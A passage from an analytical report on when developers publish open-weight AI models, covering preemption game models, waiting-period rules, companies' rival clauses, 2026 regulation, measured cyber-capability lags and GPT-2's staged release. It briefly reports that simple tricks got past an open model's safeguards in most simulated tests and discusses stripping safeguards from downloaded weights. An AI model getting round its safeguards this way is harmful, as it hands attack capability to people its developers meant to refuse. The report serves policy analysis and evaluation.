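These figures again assume that both firms release together. If the follower waited for its own best date, as it should, welfare without a rule would be about 0.06 instead of −0.59. The minimum standard would still be much better.

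The standard works because a firm cannot get ahead of its rival by releasing a worse model. In this case, firms need until time 2.64 to meet the best standard. That is later than a lone firm would choose to release, so both firms release as soon as they meet it. The tax makes firms pay for the harm but leaves them the reward for coming first, so they still release too early.

Using the European Union's AI Act as an example, Qi points out that officials have struggled to define the technical standards and that a company may release its model earlier in a country without them. The second problem is worse for open weights than for a hosted service, because anyone can download weights published elsewhere.

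A quality standard may also be unsuitable for weights, because further development does not always make a real model safer. A standard for open weights would have to set a limit on the harm people could do after removing a model's safeguards, and some capable models might never meet that standard.

### Does a waiting period make models worse?

Qi considers a rule under which a firm must announce that its model is finished, stop developing it, and wait for a period Δ before releasing it. Qi argues that firms respond by announcing exactly Δ earlier, so they release on the same date as before, but with worse models. Qi calls this the paper's "most striking result". With a waiting period of 0.19, quality falls from 0.32 to 0.17.

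Qi's own equations give a different answer. A firm that announces first, at time a, releases at a + Δ with a model of quality q(a). Its payoff is

α × e^(−r(a + Δ)) × q(a)

The follower must also wait Δ, so its payoff contains the factor e^(−rΔ) too. When Qi sets the two payoffs equal, this factor cancels and leaves the original equation for the preemption time. The firms therefore announce at 0.38, the date they would have released without the rule, and release at 0.57. Quality stays at 0.32. Welfare is −0.58, slightly better than with no rule, because the harm comes later.

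Qi also says that a waiting period would improve quality if firms could continue development during it, but this does not follow either. In that case, a firm's payoff would depend only on its release date, so it would announce 0.19 earlier and release the same model at 0.38. The rule would change nothing unless the waiting period was longer than 0.38 or the regulator refused to accept announcements of unfinished models. Qi has in effect assigned the early announcement to the wrong case, because freezing the model during the wait stops firms from getting round the rule.

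Even if freezing did lower quality, a review could be worth the loss if it revealed something. Qi's firms know everything about their models from the start, so a review would reveal nothing new. In the worked example, society gets 4 from an immediate release and 22.8 if a test during the wait can stop a dangerous release. Society would do better without the test only if the value of a safe model fell from 30 to about 5.

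For this to work, somebody must be able to stop the release. In Qi's extension with uncertain quality, a waiting period is even more harmful, partly because a firm cannot withdraw its model after announcing it. A regulator could allow withdrawal. The firm would then keep the most valuable part of its option to wait, the freedom not to publish after bad news.

Qi's real-world example of a waiting period is China's filing system, which has required companies to submit generative AI services for a security assessment since August 2023. Chinese developers have produced Kimi K3 and the later DeepSeek models under this system, so it has not prevented them from making good models. This is only weak evidence about Qi's prediction, because nobody knows how good the models would have been without the system.

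### Leahy's decision

The clearest case of one developer holding back because of another is that of Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich. In June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding as part of its staged release. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July, but decided not to after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He explained why in an essay called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*.

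Leahy did not think that GPT-2 was very dangerous. He worried that somebody would eventually build a model that was, and that its developer would need to be able to withhold it without others immediately undercutting the decision. If he published, he would teach companies that caution was pointless. In terms of the repeated game, he gave up a small reward in the current round to make cooperation more likely in later ones.

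His case shows that an appeal to shared norms can change a planned release date. But he had no investors or customers to answer to, and his model turned out to be considerably weaker than OpenAI's. One person's decision to wait also cannot overcome the unilateralist's curse while others remain free to publish. His decision had little effect on when comparable weights appeared, because two other students published a replication in August.

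### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have since added rival clauses to their safety policies, which let a developer relax its limits if competitors do not observe similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

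Such a clause could support cooperation by warning rivals that OpenAI will not accept a disadvantage indefinitely. It could also give OpenAI an excuse to follow the least careful company. The conditions make the first reading more plausible, because OpenAI could act only on a release that had already happened, not on a forecast. It would also have to announce the change, so outsiders could see when it used the clause, although OpenAI would still be judging its own compliance.

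In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their deployment, if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on, according to Qi. In the revised policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic still committed to delaying in some circumstances, but only if it believed it had a significant lead.

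Qi describes the revision as direct confirmation of the preemption model. The model does predict it, since a company that is alone in promising to wait gets the worst outcome in the game. However, a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons would probably give the same explanation. The promise also concerned training and deployment of closed models, so it isn't direct evidence about when developers publish weights.

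DeepSeek now considers its rivals' releases as part of its ordinary procedure. On 3 December 2026 it published a risk policy, described in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), that assigns each model to one of three tiers separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | Abilities in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
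|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of unacceptable risks, measures to reduce risk, tests without external safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Proof of a documented safety margin below critical thresholds, and the committee's approval |

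Under these rules, a developer that holds back a model can delay a rival's release without any agreement between them. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly worse at hacking than one Moonshot is about to publish. If Moonshot publishes, DeepSeek's model falls into L1 and can follow under standard procedures. If Moonshot holds back, DeepSeek's model may be the best open one, which would put it in L2 and subject it to the extra tests.

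Every stronger open model from a rival also makes it easier for DeepSeek to publish, and a stronger closed model can move a DeepSeek model from L3 to L2. The policy therefore has the weakness of any comparison with a rising baseline, though L3's safety margin requirement depends less on what rivals do. DeepSeek also has considerable freedom in choosing a model's tier, because it relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits.

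### The letters of July 2026

Kimi K3 made this an urgent political question. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model alarmed Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese companies it accused of distilling American models.

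On 24 July technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and Google and OpenAI joined within days. The signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control published weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open weights let many more people find and fix weaknesses.

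Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. But he thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

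The two sides disagree more about who should have to produce evidence, and when, than about openness. The companies that signed the letter want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants developers to test for such harms before they publish. Testing first makes more sense because publication is irreversible. The letter's best counterargument is that tests might not show how much defenders would benefit, since much of that benefit appears only after many people have used the weights.

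Amodei added that testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's agreement. He thought China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, since these weapons threaten it too. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic would gain if rivals had to delay cheap open-weight models, but Amodei's proposal would also apply to its own models.

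A day after Amodei's reply, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published another statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The statement concerned AI systems that speed up AI research, not the publication of weights, and it did not commit anybody to slow down. But it shows that many people inside competing companies would prefer a slower pace if others kept to it, and mutual promises could help in that situation.

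### Why China permits open release

An agreement would have little effect without China, because most of the capable open-weight models come from there. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the Chinese government can stop its companies from publishing weights, and so must have considered the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. In a speech that July, President Xi Jinping encouraged openness but also called for security and control. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these aims.

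Cheung and Wang explain why China has favoured openness so far. It has far less computing power than the United States, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5 per cent as much. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. It also lets Chinese government offices, banks and armed forces run models offline, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off.

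This is a problem for Amodei's proposals, which include tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Such controls may well delay the training of powerful Chinese models, but they could also make developers more willing to publish the weights of those models, including dangerous ones. A company that lacks the chips to serve its customers has more reason to let others run its models.

Chinese experts have proposed limits that depend on a model's abilities. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested in May 2026 that developers should only have to register basic models, while more advanced models would face export controls and a security assessment. In principle, developers would not publish models that affected national security. The Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren,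 July 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had signalled plans to restrain open-weight models.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would cover transferring the technology abroad but not serving foreign users through websites and apps. Days later, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release their models openly. So the government was building a system that could delay releases, while still allowing them.

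### Rules in force by December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had adopted no measure that required both American and Chinese developers to test their models or wait before publishing weights.

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a US executive order of 2 June created voluntary national security assessments and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. On 29 September the heads of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee read the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

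Independent audits could help companies see whether their rivals keep their promises. But the accord contains no shared release standard for the auditors to apply, and Chinese developers did not sign it.

Senators were discussing a stronger law in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop a release. The Commerce Secretary could also send officials to test a company's products, according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Trump suggested that existing powers were sufficient, so the draft had little chance of becoming law.

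California, New York and Illinois have laws on advanced AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's law leaves companies to design their own methods of managing risk and lets public bodies check their claims.

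The European Union has the strongest testing rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate such models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported that month. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a restriction may come too late for open weights.

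The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two leaders agreed in November that humans should remain in charge of military decisions involving AI. The incident channel might eventually help each government learn whether the other's developers had released something dangerous, but neither agreement limits what developers may publish.

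Even American companies that wanted to coordinate with each other could run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for an exemption so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed in October that laboratories using the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The proposal aims to increase the number of American releases, but it would also give each company less reason to rush, because each would know when its rivals would publish.

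### Evidence that restraint spreads

There are good theoretical reasons to think that one developer's restraint can delay another's release, but there is little evidence of how often it does. Developers that release models close together may be reacting to each other, or they may have had the same chips and techniques at the same time. A long period without releases is also ambiguous, because rivals may have had nothing ready.

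A more convincing test would compare how soon rivals publish after a developer releases its weights with how soon they publish after one withholds them. Even if restraint halved a rival's hazard rate, a researcher would need about 65 rival releases, split evenly between the two situations, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If restraint cut the rate to a quarter, about 16 would be enough. The researcher would also have to account for developers tending to withhold their most advanced models, which rivals would take longer to match anyway.

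Evidence about individual decisions can be more informative. Leahy announced a release date, then changed his mind and explained why. A company could provide similar evidence by recording its planned date, postponing the release after a rival agreed to wait, and publishing its reasons. The evidence would be even stronger if the company released the model soon after the rival broke the agreement.

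DeepSeek's new policy may produce some of this evidence. The company must state in each future model card which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. If a card shows that DeepSeek delayed a model for extra tests because no rival had published a stronger one, that will be direct evidence that rivals' restraint affects its timing. If DeepSeek keeps to its usual schedule whatever tier its models fall into, the policy will have made little difference.

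## How soon comparable weights appear

The four views rest on different guesses about how soon comparable weights appear, what past delays have gained, and how much being first is worth. If comparable weights took years to appear, a developer could finish its tests without worrying about rivals, but if they took days, it would have time for almost no testing. The best measurements come from cybersecurity, where two government institutes have tested open and closed models on the same tasks.

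### What the British and American institutes measured

In a study published in July 2026, AISI matched each leading open model with a closed model that was about as good at hacking, and counted the months between their releases.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. The easiest 18 suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually take a specialist with at least ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

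AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to compromise fully. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, so overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

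AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

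AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, so a patient attacker may face a shorter lag than the study suggests. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI is less confident in those results because it used only a few networks. The study covers only hacking. AISI also warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would match the latest jump in ability, which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

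The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately tested GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai), and reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2.

CAISI's scores also show how much the measured lag depends on the choice of test. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 93. Any lag will look short on a test where every good model scores close to full marks. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80. Zhipu had rated its model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

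There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks.

### General ability and hacking

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. Using this index, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from Epoch AI's estimate of three months in October 2025. This lag grew slightly while the one AISI measured for hacking shrank, so the results don't clearly show that open models are steadily catching up.

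A more recent estimate, from Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index. For each open model, it counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score to the release of the open model's weights. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind.

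Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking than its general score would suggest. AISI joined CAISI in testing the hosted version instead of waiting for the weights, and the two published preliminary results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

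One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model must build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

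The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the contrast. The US government has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about programming and little about attacks. If this is right, a developer can lengthen the lag for a dangerous ability by blocking that ability in its hosted service. But a rival can also train its model directly on hacking, as Zhipu did a few weeks later with GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

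| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |

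### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the lag briefly seemed to have vanished. On the 12th, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the US government's export rule, and within days anyone could download GLM-5.2.

Accounts differ on whether GLM-5.2 came out on 13 or 16 June. The news aggregator PulseAugur carried the story by the 14th, in *US restricts Anthropic's 'Mythos-class' AI, Zhipu AI releases open-weight GLM-5.2*. But CAISI, which downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, dates the open-weight release to the 16th. On Thursday 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the model as released "last week", which fits the 16th but not the 13th. The earlier date probably refers to an announcement or hosted access. A lag ends when people can download the weights, so 16 June is the date to use.

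PulseAugur also wrote that the suspension prompted Zhipu to release the model. At most, the suspension probably changed the release date, because nobody can train a model like GLM-5.2 in four days.

Some reports went further and treated GLM-5.2 as a replacement for what Anthropic had switched off. SecureWorld's *Alert* ran a headline saying the model had matched Mythos at finding bugs. The evidence was a test in which the security company Semgrep asked AI systems to find one kind of flaw, where a website lets users open other people's records by changing a number in a request. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored between 32 and 37. The test did not compare GLM-5.2 with Mythos, so it could not show that the two were equal.

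Even a fair match at finding bugs would have proved little because, as Epoch AI points out, finding a flaw and building a working attack on it are separate skills. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed to beat Mythos in several tests. Mythos Preview stood out at building attacks. CAISI scored it at 57 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent. Foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's newest models could download a model about as good at hacking as one from February.

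### Whether open weights have matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best available test of AISI's warning about jumps. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), called its ability to build attacks a "step-change" over earlier models.

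GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not come close to it, but GLM-5.3 did. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Zhipu published the model's weights on 25 August, 140 days after Anthropic's announcement.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview perform about equally well on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in real software. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview. Each developer tested its own model, so the small difference doesn't show that either is better.

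GLM-5.3 also seems to have nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building attacks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench in Zhipu's own testing. CAISI had measured 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. Zhipu and CAISI may have run the test differently, so this comparison could easily be wrong by several points. By then Anthropic also had a newer model, Mythos 5, which scored 78 per cent according to the same article.

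Other tests confirm that GLM-5.3 can build attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI used the fact that Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, and the victim only had to click once. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good at developing attack code as GLM-5.2, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

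Anthropic accepted that its lead over open weights had ended. On 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants governments to require tests before release, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But it has little commercial reason to say that a rival's free model has caught up with one of its own.

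The evidence for a match is weakest on long attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and the model completed 3 of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but was behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Mythos Preview also improved after its announcement. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

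Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months does not settle the matter, because the result depends on the date one counts back from. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open model scored about the same as the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from that date gives late March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared, but counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was publicly known.

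By December 2026, open-weight models had matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws and roughly matched it at turning them into attacks, but probably not at carrying out long attacks unaided. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro may have matched it there too, but its general score cannot show this, because Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its own general score suggested.

### Why the lag is not the hazard rate

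A developer deciding whether to wait needs to know the hazard rate for comparable weights, which is the chance that they appear in a given month if they haven't already. The lag alone does not give this rate, so a lag of about five months does not necessarily mean that the developer can expect comparable weights in about five months.

That may be roughly right for Anthropic or OpenAI, because open-weight developers first have to catch up with them, but it is quite wrong for Moonshot. When Moonshot finishes a model, its closest rivals may be about to publish models just as good. How far they all trail the best closed model does not indicate how soon those rivals will publish.

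The succession of leading open models at hacking gives a better idea of what such a developer faces.

| Leading open model at hacking | Weights published | Days until better open weights appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 29 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | At least 59 |

The last figure runs to 23 October, when Epoch AI still ranked GLM-5.3 first. The estimate of a constant hazard rate is the number of events divided by the total time in which they could have happened. Here that is 2 events in 129 days, or 5.7 a year, with an average wait of about nine weeks. At that rate, the publication trigger in the earlier preemption model falls to about 1.1 times cost. The true rate for comparable weights could be higher, because a rival's model only has to be about as good, not better.

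With only two events, though, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.7 to 20 events a year. The average wait could therefore be anywhere from 18 days to almost 18 months.

Even for a developer at the frontier, an average lag does not show how the risk changes over time. Suppose comparable weights always appear between four and seven months after a closed model, with every date in that range equally likely, so that the average lag is 5.5 months. A constant hazard rate with the same average would imply a 42 per cent chance of a rival release in the first three months, when the true chance is zero. If nothing has appeared after five months, the constant rate implies a 17 per cent chance for the following month, when the true chance is 50 per cent. A developer in this position could safely run a three-month test at the beginning, but starting the same test in month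 four would be a large risk.

Some of the published lags also leave out closed models that no open model has matched yet, because researchers usually start with an open model and look back for a closed one that it equals. This makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. For example, GLM-5.2's lag of four months was measured against Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview had gone unmatched for 70 days when GLM-5.2 came out, and it was still unmatched after 111 days, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.

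Researchers also count the lag from a model's public release, which is a problem because a developer deciding whether to publish starts waiting when it finishes training, possibly months earlier. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Large jumps

The wait for GLM-5.3 was 140 days, or 4.6 months, which is within AISI's ordinary range. Rivals would probably take longer to match a large jump in ability than a small one, and AISI was right not to assume otherwise. But even if open models needed until December to match Mythos Preview at long attacks, the wait would be about eight months.

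Zhipu's method explains part of this speed. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training, the cheaper stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model particular skills. Zhipu published the two sets of weights only 70 days apart. Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities, although the card describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected.

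If a large jump always required a new base model, other developers could watch for the enormous amount of computing needed to train one. A jump from post-training gives much less warning, and a rival that looks four months behind may already have a base model good enough to catch up. In June Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data for a competitive frontier model. He may still be right about the very best models, but Zhipu quickly came close to one of the best models from April without a new base model.

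GLM-5.3 is also some evidence against the idea that withholding a model altogether protects it from imitation. Outsiders could hardly have distilled Mythos Preview on a large scale, because only selected partners had access to it, but they may have distilled other models. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 could be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which were both on general sale.

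One case is not enough to show how long comparable weights usually take to appear after a jump in capability. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, so the techniques may already have been spreading. A jump that only one laboratory knows how to make could take much longer to match.

### Weights that few people can run

The publication date of comparable weights is only the earliest date anybody can use them. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model with 700 billion parameters. In the compressed form CAISI used, each parameter takes one byte, so the weights alone fill about 700 gigabytes of memory. CAISI ran them on rented data-centre processors. Kimi K3 is four times as large as the GLM base model.

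The licence may also affect how soon people who depend on a hosting company can use the model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with the company. Attackers may therefore get a substitute from the same release sooner than defenders, because criminals can ignore a licence and a hospital's security team probably will not.

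Hardware is less of an obstacle for an attacker who needs a result only once. Epoch AI puts the price of a working attack on Firefox at about $1,000, and at that price a criminal group does not need to own any processors. For someone who wants to run thousands of attempts in private, the cost of the machines could delay a substitute until an equally capable smaller model appears.

### Records that would give a usable estimate

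A usable estimate would start from a fixed level of a dangerous ability, such as completing The Last Ones in half of all attempts. For every model that reached this level, researchers would record when its developer finished training it, when outsiders first got access, and when someone else first published the weights of a model that matched this level. Models that nobody had matched yet would stay in the data, with the length of time they had gone unmatched so far.

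The tests would have to stay private so that developers could not train on them. Testers would also have to remove each open model's safeguards and give it some cheap extra training, as a real attacker would. The record should include how much hardware and money a successful attack takes, because these determine who has a substitute.

Researchers would then need separate estimates for developers at the frontier and for those with several close rivals. Estimating a constant rate to within a factor of two would take about 8 matched models in each group, and estimating it to within a factor of 1.5 would take about 24. At the pace of 2026, researchers could collect 8 for the developers with close rivals in about a year and a half.

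AISI and CAISI already have many of the scores, but they generally do not have the dates on which developers finished training. Companies keep these dates secret but could share them with the institutes in confidence. The institutes could then also see how often a rival had a comparable model ready and chose not to publish it, which they cannot learn by comparing release dates.

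## What four delayed releases gained

OpenAI learned in 2019 that rivals often hold back finished models. It announced the language model GPT-2 that February but withheld the largest version. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had published weights for a model as large as the one it was withholding.

GPT-2 is one of four well-documented cases in which a developer held back a model's weights before publishing them. The others are OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. The waits lasted from ten days to almost nine months, and the developers used the time very differently.

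### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, but did not promise to publish the largest version.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version published | What OpenAI did at that stage |
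|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Announced the model and explained why it was withholding the rest |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing the larger versions with research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a final report with its partners' findings |

Commey calls this staged release the standard example of using time as a policy instrument. Releasing smaller versions first let OpenAI watch what people did with a similar but weaker model, which it could not have done by simply waiting.

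The worked example shows why publishing a small version first can help. Suppose laboratory tests reveal nothing, so that publishing the full model is worth 4 to society now and 3.8 one period later. A small version that does 30 per cent of the good and 30 per cent of the harm is worth 1.2 if published now. If people's use of it exposes half of all dangerous models in time, publishing the rest a period later, only if no danger has appeared, is worth 0.95 × 0.7 × (24 − 10) = 9.3. The total is 10.5, compared with 4 for publishing everything now. The gain disappears if the small version is too weak to do whatever makes the large one dangerous.

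OpenAI reported what it had learned in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), published that November, and in its announcement of the last set of weights. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest version about 95 per cent of the time, which the company considered not reliable enough to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

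The Cornell survey made OpenAI more inclined to publish the largest version, because it was barely more convincing than the 774-million-parameter version already out. But most of the increase in credibility had come with that earlier version, which OpenAI published before it reported these scores, so the survey supported the final release better than the one before it.

### The OpenGPT-2 replication

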